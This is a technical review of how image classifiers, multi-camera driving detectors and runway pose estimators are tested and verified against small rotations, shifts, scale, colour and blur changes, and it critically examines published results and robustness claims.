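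Some of these errors could have come from the black wedges that rotation leaves at the edges, or from the loss of whatever the rotation pushed out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the photographs on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and accuracy at the worst grid point was even lower, at 15.38%. Cropping therefore does not explain the failures. The filling method does affect accuracy, so a test report should state it. On CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network trained on rotated and shifted images with black filling scored 59.87% on the grid when the test also used black, and 40.55% when the test filled the gaps with mirrored pixels.

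Training ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted images raised its accuracy under one random change from 63.39% to 68.60%, but raised its worst-case accuracy on the grid only from 31.42% to 32.90%. A supplier who reported only the average would show a clear improvement even though the worst case had hardly changed. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised worst-case accuracy on the grid to 52.76%.

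All these figures come from a much wider range than the stop-sign claim covers, so they are little help in estimating how often a detector would fail within 2 degrees and 3%.

### Listing every distinct image

Testing on a grid leaves the values between its points untested. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) covers those values without assuming that the model responds smoothly. Its program, VeriVis, relies on an image having finitely many pixels. If the software rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest whole pixel, a tiny change of angle usually produces exactly the same image, so the tester needs only one query for each distinct image.

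As the angle grows, each pixel moves along a circle around the centre of the image. Its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates the angles of all these crossings and tests enough of them to cover every image the rotation can produce. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees, there are at most 95,496 angles to test. The paper's introduction gives this number for images of 299 by 299 pixels, but its detailed results list 225,552 for that size. A rough count supports the detailed results. Each of the 50,176 pixels in the smaller image crosses about eight lines, and pixels come in groups of four that cross at the same angles, so there are about 98,000 different angles.

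If the model passes at every listed angle, this proves that it passes at every angle in the range, however abruptly its output jumps. The method also works when the interface returns only a final label, because the tester doesn't need scores to guide the search.

The list is complete only for nearest-pixel rounding. With bilinear sampling, which GeoRobust uses, brightness changes continuously with the angle, so almost every angle gives a new image. Storing brightness in 256 levels makes the number of images finite again, but that number is far larger than with nearest-pixel rounding and depends on the photograph. The same limitation applies to shifts, because nearest-pixel rounding allows only whole-pixel shifts, while bilinear sampling also allows shifts by a fraction of a pixel. For whole-pixel shifts, both methods produce the same images.

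Shifts of a fraction of a pixel can affect a model. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested models designed to ignore whole-pixel shifts. The models kept their accuracy on a grid of whole-pixel shifts but lost a little on a grid of half-pixel shifts. A real camera doesn't move the scene in whole pixels, so testing a complete list of rotations proves more about the rotation software and the model than about the effect of a tilted camera bracket.

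The other limit is computing time. On a laptop with a graphics processor, VeriVis took about 12 minutes per photograph to check rotations of up to 2 degrees for VGG-19, an older classifier. When changes are combined, the number of images to check is the product of the number of options for each change. For the stop-sign claim on a 224-pixel image, there would be 95,496 angles, 169 whole-pixel shifts and, extrapolating from the counts that Pei and colleagues give, roughly 1,500 scale factors. That makes about 24 billion images, or four and a half years of queries for one photograph at VGG-19's speed. This list assumes that software rounds after each change, so software that applies all the changes at once and rounds at the end can produce images that are not on it.

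Pei and colleagues tested the rotation range of the stop-sign claim, but on classifiers and with ten photographs per model. VGG-16 changed its answer at an average of 8,783 of the listed angles per photograph, about 9%, and VGG-19 at 25,308, or 27%. One or two photographs with unusually many changes could account for much of either average. VeriVis tested whether the answer stayed the same under rotation, so these counts measure changed answers rather than wrong ones.

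### GeoRobust against random choice and grids

Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on a ResNet50 that classified 74% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scale changes of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, a tenth of the image width. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method counted as robust, with the number of queries per photograph in brackets.

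| Allowed changes | GeoRobust | Random choice | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Scale | 59% (679) | 59% (2,000) | 59% (2,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Scale and shift | 57% (1,170) | 60% (6,000) | 57% (10,000) |
| All three | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

With all three kinds of change, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per photograph and the grid took 251. GeoRobust reached the same percentage as the grid with about 1/77 as many queries.

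But the columns count different things. Those for random choice and the grid include every correctly classified photograph that no tested change made the model misclassify. GeoRobust's column includes such a photograph only if the estimated lower bound on its loss is also above zero. Suppose the model classified 74 of 100 photographs correctly and both the grid and GeoRobust reported 46%. The grid would have found counterexamples for 28 photographs, but GeoRobust could have found them for only 25 and left three undecided. Equal percentages therefore don't show that the two methods found counterexamples for the same number of photographs, or for the same ones.

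With random choice, 59% of photographs counted as robust to scaling alone and 60% as robust to scaling and shifting together. The true percentage cannot be higher for the combination, because the combined range includes every change of scale alone. With 6,000 queries spread over three parameters, random choice therefore missed failures that it had found with 2,000 queries on one parameter.

A grid can miss failures in the same way. If the 100,000 points were spread evenly over the four parameters, each parameter would have about 18 values. Neighbouring angles would be more than 2 degrees apart and neighbouring shifts 2.6 pixels apart. Only one or two angles would fall within the rotation range of the stop-sign claim. Agreement with such a grid is good evidence that GeoRobust finds broad failures efficiently, but it can't confirm that the remaining photographs are safe, because both methods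 can miss a narrow failure.

How often this happens is uncertain. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared its usual grid with a finer one of 7,500 rotations and shifts and found only minor further losses of accuracy, which suggests that most failures in those experiments were broad. However, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran GeoRobust's ImageNet setting on five classifiers with a modified search, SimpleDIRECT. It found counterexamples for more photographs than the DIRECT-based search did, and in less time, so the older search had missed some.

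Wang and colleagues also compared GeoRobust with a grid of 2,000 points for a single parameter, on CIFAR10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both methods gave the same percentage in all five tests, such as 74.8% for CIFAR10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees. When only one parameter varies, GeoRobust in effect tries its whole grid, so these tests compared a coarse grid with a fine one.

In longer ResNet50 runs, the lowest loss stopped changing, but the estimated lower bound kept changing because the search kept finding steeper slopes. A photograph that counts as verified when the search stops could therefore become undecided if the search ran for a few more iterations, even without a new counterexample.

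### Undecided photographs in the 18-model benchmark

The largest experiment by Wang and colleagues applied the same combined range to 18 ImageNet classifiers, with at most 3,000 queries per photograph. They report two percentages for each model besides its ordinary accuracy. "Attack" accuracy is the share of photographs that the model still classified correctly after the worst change found. "Verified" accuracy is the share with a positive estimated bound. Photographs that count towards attack accuracy but not verified accuracy are undecided.

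Subtracting the published figures from one another sorts all the photographs into four groups.

| Model | Wrong before any change | Broken by the search | Undecided | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 35.6% | 53.8% | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet152 | 20.6% | 25.6% | 7.6% | 46.2% |
| Swin | 19.8% | 45.6% | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 14.4% | 20.0% | 7.4% | 58.2% |

Swin and BEiT are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Swin has an attack accuracy of 34.6% and a verified accuracy of 13.2%, so the search left more than a fifth of the photographs undecided. The large version of BEiT has an attack accuracy of 65.6% and a verified accuracy of 58.2%.

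If many photographs are undecided, the observed slopes were steep relative to the remaining margin. The undecided group could contain many hidden failures or none. A tester can submit more queries for these photographs, but many may stay undecided because a longer search can also find steeper slopes.

Attack accuracy and verified accuracy can rank networks differently. Swin has higher attack accuracy than Inception v3, an older convolutional network (34.6% against 28.2%), but lower verified accuracy (13.2% against 24.2%). Only the attack figure is a firm limit, because the verified figure rests on an estimate. Swin's true worst-case accuracy on these photographs is therefore at most 34.6%, but it could be below 13.2%.

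### Are larger models more robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, but the results support this only weakly. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between size and attack accuracy is about 0.2, and between size and verified accuracy about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Correlations this small easily arise by chance among 18 models.

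The best evidence that larger models have higher attack accuracy comes from pairs that share a design. The large version of BEiT scored 65.6% and the base version 56.4%. The large and base versions of ViT, the original vision transformer, scored 49.2% and 41.2%. But two ViT models of almost the same size differ by much more, with 41.2% for the one that uses 16-pixel patches and 23.4% for the one that uses 32-pixel patches. The smallest model, gMLP, has 19 million parameters and scored 40.8%, higher than Swin, which has 88 million.

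In the ResNet family, attack accuracy jumps from 10.6% for ResNet34 to 54.0% for ResNet50, which has only about a fifth more parameters. It stays about the same up to ResNet152 (53.8%), which has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet50. Design or training probably explains the jump better than size does.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that adding layers helps more than widening them. Compared with ResNet50, the wider version lost 4.6 points of attack accuracy and the deeper ResNet101 gained 0.2. Both appear to have considerably higher verified accuracy than ResNet50, but the ResNet50 result is doubtful because it is 31.12% in the benchmark and 46% in the comparison with the grid, under the same range of changes. The model's ordinary accuracy also differs, at 78.4% and 74%, so the two runs probably used different photographs or weights.

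The benchmark's results do match Engstrom and colleagues' finding that training against small adversarial changes to individual pixels gives little protection against rotation and translation. Such training raised Inception v3's attack accuracy by only 2.4 points in the benchmark, and in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on MNIST it made the worst case far worse. A supplier's evidence of robustness to pixel noise therefore cannot replace a geometric test.

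### Results on newer models

Newer models trained on far more data remain sensitive to very small shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight change in camera direction. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in general-purpose image encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, though a changed representation doesn't always change the final answer. They also tested networks built to withstand cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Realistic one-pixel shifts, which bring new scenery into the frame, still fooled these networks 11% of the time.

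*Alias-Free ViT* tested how shifting an image affects a classifier's final answer. On a grid of shifts of up to six pixels, the worst shift reduced the accuracy of ordinary transformers by 25% for a very small model and 14% for a larger one, relative to their normal accuracy. Redesigned versions lost 2% and less than 1%, respectively. Changing the architecture can therefore remove much of a model's sensitivity to shifts.

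Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, frequently failed after shifts of a few pixels. Answers that stayed the same under small changes were also much more likely to be correct. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, changed at least one answer on about 37.6% of images across a set of natural changes. The set included rotation, but overlaid text did the most damage, so the total cannot be used as a failure rate for geometric changes.

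Some recent evaluations leave out rotation, shift and scale changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine other kinds of change, including compression, blur, fog and noise, at five evenly spaced strengths each. For rotation, *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports improvements for CLIP on ImageNet, using eight orientations 45 degrees apart. A mounting error of 2 degrees falls well within the gaps between these orientations. The 2023 benchmark has no evident successor that searches combined rotations, shifts and scale changes on this generation of models.

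## Experiments on driving detectors and pose estimation

Unlike a classifier, a driving detector outputs a list of objects with positions. Changing the image may cause it to misplace some objects, miss others and report objects that do not exist. To search for the worst change, a tester needs a single number that increases as these errors get worse.

Wang and colleagues constructed such a number in their 2024 paper on bird's-eye-view detectors, which combine images from several cameras and place each object on a map of the ground. They tested the detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of drives filmed by six cameras around a car. The final version appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2025.

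### A target that changes gradually

The usual measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the detector finds more of the real objects or outputs fewer wrong boxes. On nuScenes, a box is correct if its centre lies within a ground-plane distance τ of the centre of a real object of the same class. Each box can match only one object.

If τ is 2 m, a car that the detector places 1.9 m from its true position counts in full, and a car that it places 2.1 m away does not count at all. This makes mAP a poor guide for a search, because it stays flat while a box drifts towards the limit and jumps when the box crosses it. Wang and colleagues therefore use a sum of capped distances:

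L(θ) = Σ over real objects v of min(d_v(θ), τ)

Here d_v(θ) is the distance from object v to the nearest predicted box of the same class after the change θ. The goal of the search is to maximize L.

Suppose a detector places three cars 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 m from their true positions, so L is 1.0. A change to the images increases these errors to 1.9, 0.5 and 3.5 m. L rises to 1.9 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 4.4, and the number of matches falls from three to two. The first car still counts as a match, but its larger error has already raised L, so L measures the search's progress before that match is lost. Moving the third car's box even further away would not raise L further, because each error is capped at 2.0 m.

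The tester needs only the positions and classes of the final boxes to compute L, so this search also works on a sealed device that returns no scores. The tester also needs the true position of every object, which nuScenes provides. L changes gradually only while the same boxes stay matched. If a box disappears because its confidence drops below the threshold, its distance can jump from 0.3 m to the cap, so the convergence theory behind DIRECT does not strictly apply.

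L also omits phantom objects, because it sums over real objects only. A predicted car on an empty stretch of road doesn't raise L, so a search that maximises L isn't directed towards changes that make the detector report such cars, although they could cause a vehicle to brake hard unnecessarily.

### How SimpleDIRECT chooses where to look

Wang and colleagues change each camera's image separately. Scaling and shifting use 24 parameters (four per camera), colour changes use 18 (hue, saturation and brightness for each camera), and motion blur uses 12. The study does not include rotation, so it provides no evidence about the rotation part of the stop-sign claim.

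With 24 parameters, dividing the whole cube once takes 48 queries, and each query runs a large network on six pictures. SimpleDIRECT saves queries by dividing only a few boxes in each iteration. For every box size, it takes the box with the highest L at its centre, checks that the box could offer a worthwhile improvement, and gives it a score:

score = L(c) + 0.5 × δ × K̂

Here c is the centre of the box, δ is the length of its longest side, and K̂ is the steepest slope observed around the centre. The second term estimates how much L could still rise between the centre and the edge of the box. SimpleDIRECT always divides the largest box, along with the R − 1 boxes with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues obtained the best results with R = 3. The table applies the rule to four boxes with invented values.

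| Longest side | L at the centre | Observed slope | Score | Divided when R = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 6 | 51.0 | Yes, as the largest box |
| 1/3 | 52.0 | 15 | 54.5 | Yes |
| 1/9 | 53.0 | 36 | 55.0 | Yes |
| 1/27 | 53.5 | 27 | 54.0 | No |

The smallest box has the highest L at its centre, but it has little room left for improvement.

An observed slope that is too low can lead to a false "verified" result in GeoRobust. The same error in SimpleDIRECT can only send the search to a less promising box for a while, because Wang and colleagues do not use the slope to certify anything.

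SimpleDIRECT improves modestly on the older search. In the rerun on five ImageNet classifiers, it raised the share of photographs with counterexamples by at most 0.25 percentage points and saved about a second per photograph.

### SimpleDIRECT against other searches

Wang and colleagues compared search methods on five frames of six pictures each from the small validation set of nuScenes. They tested two versions of the detector PETR, one using ResNet50 to process the pictures and the other using VoVNet. Each search could make up to 2,000 queries. Scale and shift could change by up to 10%, more than three times the range in the stop-sign claim. The paper's table of ranges swaps the limits for scaling and shifting, but its text makes the intended range clear.

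The competing methods include Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next queries the point where that model predicts the largest gain. Two simple baselines set every parameter to its limit in one direction. The table gives the average number of objects per frame that the detector still matched, so a lower number means the method found a more harmful change.

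| Method | ResNet50, scale and shift | ResNet50, colour | ResNet50, blur | VoVNet, scale and shift | VoVNet, colour | VoVNet, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| All at upper limit | 19.2 | 28.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| All at lower limit | 21.4 | 23.4 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Random search | 19.6 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 27.6 | 9.8 |
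| DIRECT | 13.8 | 24.0 | 22.4 | 9.4 | 27.2 | 7.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 15.6 | 19.8 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 24.8 | 9.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 3 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 7.2 | 26.0 | 7.0 |

Under scaling and shifting, SimpleDIRECT reduced the ResNet50 version's matches from 38.4 to 14.4, while random search reduced them only to 19.6. The original DIRECT did slightly better than SimpleDIRECT, reducing them to 13.8.

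Setting every parameter to its upper limit left 19.2 matches, about as few as 2,000 random queries did. Random draws almost never come near such an extreme, because the chance that all 24 parameters lie in the outer half of their ranges is about 1 in 17 million. A supplier who reports thousands of random trials on a six-camera system may therefore have missed a failure that one query with every parameter at a limit would have found.

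In the colour tests, SimpleDIRECT missed a worse change that Bayesian optimisation found. SimpleDIRECT reduced the ResNet50 version to 23.2 matches, while Bayesian optimisation reduced it to 19.8. SimpleDIRECT also reached a lower L (47.1 against 48.5), so its result was less severe even on the measure it was searching on. A tester who had run only SimpleDIRECT would have reported that about 23 objects per frame are still matched under the worst colour change, when fewer than 20 are.

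Five frames are too few to rank the methods reliably, but they show that a deterministic search with 2,000 queries can miss the worst case. A tester can reduce this risk by running several different searches and reporting the worst result, though this can take considerably longer. On the ResNet50 version, Bayesian optimisation took 55 minutes and SimpleDIRECT took just under 10.

### Ten detectors and a score of zero

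Wang and colleagues then ran SimpleDIRECT on ten detectors with up to 2,500 queries per frame, using the whole small validation set, which is two short drives. The table shows each detector's mAP after the worst change found.

| Detector | No change | Scale and shift | Colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 0.189 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.319 | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.180 |
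| PETR, ResNet50 | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| PETR, VoVNet, 800-pixel images | 0.341 | 0.069 | 0.155 | 0.010 |
| PETR, VoVNet, 1,600-pixel images | 0.380 | 0.105 | 0.184 | 0.093 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet101 | 0.367 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 0.229 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.429 | 0.119 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| DETR3D | 0.313 | 0.129 | 0.227 | 0.169 |
| ORA3D | 0.359 | 0.127 | 0.276 | 0.199 |
| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

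Every detector lost more than half of its mAP under scaling and shifting. Wang and colleagues call PolarFormer the most robust, which the table supports for colour and blur, but less clearly for scaling and shifting. The VoVNet version of PolarFormer was the best detector on unaltered images but kept only 28% of its mAP under scaling and shifting, where four detectors with lower ordinary mAP outperformed it. The small BEVFormer kept the largest share, 45%, though it started from the lowest score. A manufacturer therefore cannot use average performance on ordinary images to determine which detector will cope best with a changed camera.

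BEVDet's mAP fell to zero under all three kinds of change, and so did its composite nuScenes score, which also accounts for errors in the matched boxes. Earlier tests with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and fog added by software at fixed strengths, had found BEVDet considerably resistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random image changes used in BEVDet's training may have weakened it.

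If the result is real, it is a striking example of a corruption test missing a severe weakness. But a fault in the test software could also produce it, for example if the altered images reached BEVDet in the wrong format. A working detector can fail almost completely, as PETR with 800-pixel images did under blur, but PETR kept almost half of its mAP under colour changes. It is much more surprising for three unrelated kinds of change to remove every correct detection.

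Wang and colleagues do not rule out a fault as the cause of BEVDet's zero. They report no control in which images pass through the same software with every parameter set to "no change", which should leave BEVDet's score at 0.300. They tested only five other detectors to measure how performance declines as changes grow stronger. The same test on BEVDet could have revealed a sudden drop at the weakest setting. Until someone runs these checks, a safety case should not cite BEVDet's zero as evidence about BEVDet or about corruption tests.

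### Can six cameras change independently?

The search can enlarge the front camera's image by 10%, shrink the left camera's by 10% and shift the rear camera's upwards, all at once. It can also stretch an image horizontally while squeezing it vertically. Wang and colleagues justify these geometric changes on the grounds that a detector might run on a car whose cameras differ from those that recorded the training data.

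The changes would be more regular in that case. A carmaker that fits a different camera model usually fits it in several positions, so the same scale factor would apply to many of the images, and a normal lens enlarges both directions equally. Separate shifts for each camera are easier to justify because each camera has its own bracket. With one shared scale factor and two shifts per camera, the search would have 13 parameters instead of 24. If the cameras are mounted on a common frame and tilt together, three angles describe the whole change.

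Colour and blur have similar limits. Low sun can affect one camera more than the others, but the car's own motion causes most of the blur, so six unrelated blur directions are unlikely. A counterexample that depends on an impossible combination refutes only a claim that covers such combinations. The tester can check for this dependence by repeating the search with the cameras' parameters tied together.

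The correct output for an altered picture is also unclear. A bird's-eye-view detector uses calibration data (each camera's recorded position, direction and focal length) to convert a place in the picture into a place on the ground. Wang and colleagues describe how they alter the pictures but mention no matching change to the calibration data. In the example camera used for the stop-sign claim, a horizontal shift of 10% is 192 pixels. If the calibration data stayed the same, a detector that recognised a car 30 m away perfectly would still place it about 3.5 m to one side, and the detection might not be matched to the labelled car.

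Such a failure is realistic if a camera is knocked and keeps its old calibration. The remedy is to detect the misalignment and recalibrate the camera, and more training of the network may not help. To represent a camera that a workshop has replaced and recalibrated, a fair test would update the calibration data along with the picture. The published results do not separate errors in recognising objects from errors in converting their positions, so a safety case can't use them to decide which remedy is needed.

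### One change for twenty frames

The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes. At roughly ten minutes a frame, searching all of them would take about six weeks for one detector and one kind of change. Wang and colleagues instead ran SimpleDIRECT on only 300 frames, two per scene. They searched for the worst change on the first frame of each scene and applied it to the next 19 frames, then searched again on the 21st frame and used that result for the rest of the scene.

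Applying the same change to many frames also more closely matches the effect of a bent bracket. The table gives mAP under scaling and shifting. The random baseline uses the worst of five random changes for each frame.

| Detector | No change | Worst of five random changes | Optimised change, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.006 |
| BEVFormer, small, using earlier frames | 0.370 | 0.258 | 0.181 |
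| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.014 |

At face value, a single fixed distortion can almost blind two of the three detectors for half a scene, and five random trials per frame barely reveal this weakness. The comparison is uneven because SimpleDIRECT could use hundreds of times more queries on the frames it searched. The BEVFormer version that uses earlier frames did much better, but SimpleDIRECT considers single frames and ignores that history, so this version may have faced a weaker attack.

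A more serious reason for caution is that changes fitted to one frame and reused on others did more harm than changes fitted to each frame, when they should have done less. Under scaling and shifting, PolarFormer's mAP was 0.119 with changes optimised for each frame of the small validation set and 0.014 with reused changes on the full set. For colour, the figures were 0.329 and 0.019.

The two sets contain different scenes, which could account for part of the gap. A software error, such as applying each new change on top of an earlier one, could also account for it. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Someone could settle the question by reapplying the 300 optimised changes and taking separate measurements for the frames on which SimpleDIRECT ran and the frames that inherited the changes.

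### Finding a runway from a tilted camera

Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus applied GeoRobust to a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026). A neural network, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. A geometric solver then computes the aircraft's position from where the corners appear in the image.

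This application has a clearer correct answer than the six-camera test. If the aircraft banks, the corners rotate in the picture, but the aircraft's position stays the same. The corners are therefore equivariant and the position is invariant. The objective is the remaining safety margin in metres:

ℓ(θ) = 1,000 − distance between the estimated and the true position

The search minimises ℓ over roll angle, or over roll and contrast together. ℓ is negative when the position estimate is wrong by more than a kilometre. This limit is lenient, at about five times the system's median error of 201 m on ordinary images, so an image that passes the test may still give a position estimate that no pilot could use.

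Theau and Ducoffe tested 100 images from a dataset of landing approaches. They set roll limits ranging from 2 to 30 degrees and filled the gaps at the image edges with mirrored pixels. They compared GeoRobust with random search and with APGD, a gradient method. GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every roll limit. APGD did no better than random search, which extends Engstrom and colleagues' finding from classifiers to position estimates.

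Some of APGD's weakness may come from the solver it used. APGD needs gradients, which ordinary solvers don't provide, so Theau and Ducoffe gave it a substitute that does. The substitute's median error on the network's predictions was close to the original solver's (238 m against 201 m), but outliers raised its mean relative error to 58.6%.

When contrast could vary as well, GeoRobust reduced survival to nearly 0% at the most extreme setting, which allowed roll of up to 30 degrees and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times normal. Theau and Ducoffe also limited the search to between 0.1 and 5 seconds per image. With roll of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 m within 2 seconds, so the system failed on at least half of the images. The median error found by APGD levelled off at about 500 m.

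Some of these failures are missed runways. When the network finds fewer than four corners, the solver cannot run, and Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 m. A safety case would benefit from counting these failures separately, because a system that finds no runway can report that it has no position, and the crew can abandon the approach, whereas a confident estimate that is a kilometre wrong gives no such warning. The jump to 5,000 m also breaks the smoothness that the convergence proof requires. The proof assumes that the network selects the same runway detection throughout the range, and Theau and Ducoffe leave out shifts because shifts can violate this assumption.

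### The "guaranteed robustness zone"

For images taken at different distances from the runway, Theau and Ducoffe measured how much roll each method needed before fewer than 10% of the images survived. GeoRobust needed about 15 degrees at distances under 2,600 m and about 30 degrees further out. The tests stopped at 45 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe state that attacks that reach this limit without breaking the system establish a "guaranteed robustness zone".

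Their own results contradict the claim that a failed attack guarantees robustness. At most distances, APGD reached a roll angle of 45 degrees without breaking the system, but GeoRobust broke the same system at 15 to 30 degrees. A tester who accepted the claim and ran only APGD would have certified the system for one and a half to three times the roll at which it fails on nine images out of ten. The APGD runs show only that APGD, with a given computing budget, did not push survival below 10% at roll angles of up to 45 degrees.

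The 10% criterion also makes the limits look safer than they are, because nine out of ten images have already failed at the critical angle. Theau and Ducoffe write that the system must withstand roll of up to 5 degrees, which is normal in crosswinds and light turbulence. For that requirement, the relevant limit is the smallest angle at which any image fails, which can be far below 15 degrees.

Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust discards more than 80% of the search range within ten iterations, and propose that formal verification could then concentrate on the rest. They measure the remaining range as the total size of the boxes that DIRECT currently selects for division. DIRECT only ranks the other boxes lower and may return to them later, so it does not prove that they are safe.

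In the earlier three-box example, DIRECT divides the box of size 1/6 with a loss of 0.3 before the one of the same size with a loss of 0.6. If the true Lipschitz constant were 6, the loss in the unselected box could still fall to 0.6 − 6 × 1/6 = −0.4, which would be a failure. Verifying only the selected boxes would leave most of the range unproven. GeoRobust is a sensible way to choose which part to verify first, but the verifier still has to cover the whole range.

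### When a weak search looks like robustness

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same inference from a failed attack on detectors that use laser scans instead of camera images. The black-box attack, which applies the same noise pattern to every scan, typically reduced performance by less than 2.6%, and the paper concludes that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. But this was the least effective of all the attacks tested on these detectors. Its failure shows only that one noise pattern did little harm, and a black-box search that adapts to each scan might do much more.

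Comparing two searches with the same budget makes it easier to see how much the search method matters. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tests camera-based detectors that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Its method, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image, with seven parameters for the patch's position, size, softness and colour. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best patches to find small ones that reduce both the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its bounding boxes.

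PROBE and random search each had 20,000 evaluations per image per run. The table shows the percentage of the resulting patches that caused an error, first on images from the detectors' training data and then on 25 new images.

| Detector trained on | PROBE, training images | Random, training images | PROBE, new images | Random, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 42.9% | 24.3% |
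| Screws and other parts | 23.3% | 6.4% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Screws, other parts and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

These figures count patches, so they do not measure how many images had at least one counterexample. They still show that a weak search can make a detector look more robust than it is. On new images, the third detector almost never failed under random search, but PROBE's patches caused errors about twenty times as often as random search's. PROBE's patches also caused errors more often on new images than on training images for all three detectors, which is a reason to exclude training images from robustness tests.

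Isaku and colleagues also applied patches found on one detector to the others. An assessor with little access to a supplier's model might likewise search on a substitute. Patches found on the second detector caused errors in the first 29.8% of the time, but patches found on the first and second caused errors in the third only 0.8% and 2.4% of the time, respectively. A direct search on the third detector reached 15.2%. Counterexamples from a substitute model are worth trying, but if the supplier's model passes them all, a direct search may still find many failures.

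Access to the weights can also help a search find failures, depending on how the image is changed. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) looked for small noisy patches that make a camera-guided rover leave its track. Each set of patches had to work on 51 representative images, to avoid fitting it to a single frame. In simulation, a query-only search that placed patches at random had a median success rate of 53.85%. An evolutionary search without gradients reached 57.5%, and adding gradients to find the most influential parts of the image raised the rate to 70%.

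Gradients helped little when Engstrom and colleagues, and Theau and Ducoffe, used them to adjust one or a few parameters that affect the whole image. Sohail and colleagues used gradients to choose where in the image to place a patch, and that choice has far more options. A tester who can only query the model is therefore at a greater disadvantage when searching for harmful patches, such as dirt on part of a lens, than when searching for harmful rotations.

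Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 of their patch sets on the physical rover, which left its track with 43 of them. They had run each set twice in simulation, and with those 43, the simulated rover had stayed on the track in about a third of the runs.

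## Proofs and statistical guarantees for the same transformations

Formal verification can prove that a model gives the right answer for every change in the parameter range, which a search that finds no failure cannot do. Statistical methods support the weaker claim that, with a stated confidence, the model fails on no more than a certain share of the range. Researchers have applied both to rotations, shifts and scale changes.

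### Enclosing every pixel between two lines

A proof about all rotations from −2 to 2 degrees has to cover infinitely many images. A verifier, the program that constructs the proof, replaces them with a larger set that is easier to describe. The simplest description gives each pixel an interval, such as a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. This set also contains images in which one pixel has the value it would take at −2 degrees and its neighbour has the value it would take at 2 degrees. No single rotation produces such an image, but the proof still fails if the network misclassifies it.

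DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids many of these impossible images. It bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the rotation angle, so the bounds for all pixels use the same angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds these functions.

Suppose a pixel next to the white border of a stop sign has a brightness of 0.2 at −2 degrees, 0.5 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at 2 degrees. DeepG computes the line that is as close to these samples as possible on average without going above any of them, which is 0.4 + 0.1θ at angle θ. The pixel's brightness could still fall below this line between the samples. DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap, meaning the brightness minus the line's value, can change, say 0.15 per degree. It divides the range of angles into small pieces, computes the gap in the middle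 of each piece, and subtracts the most the gap could shrink between there and the edge of the piece. For pieces 0.1 degrees wide, that is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. If the smallest gap at any midpoint is −0.02, the gap is nowhere below −0.0275. DeepG lowers the line by 0.0275, to 0.3725 + 0.1θ, and the brightness then provably never falls below it at any angle in the range. It finds the upper line in the same way.

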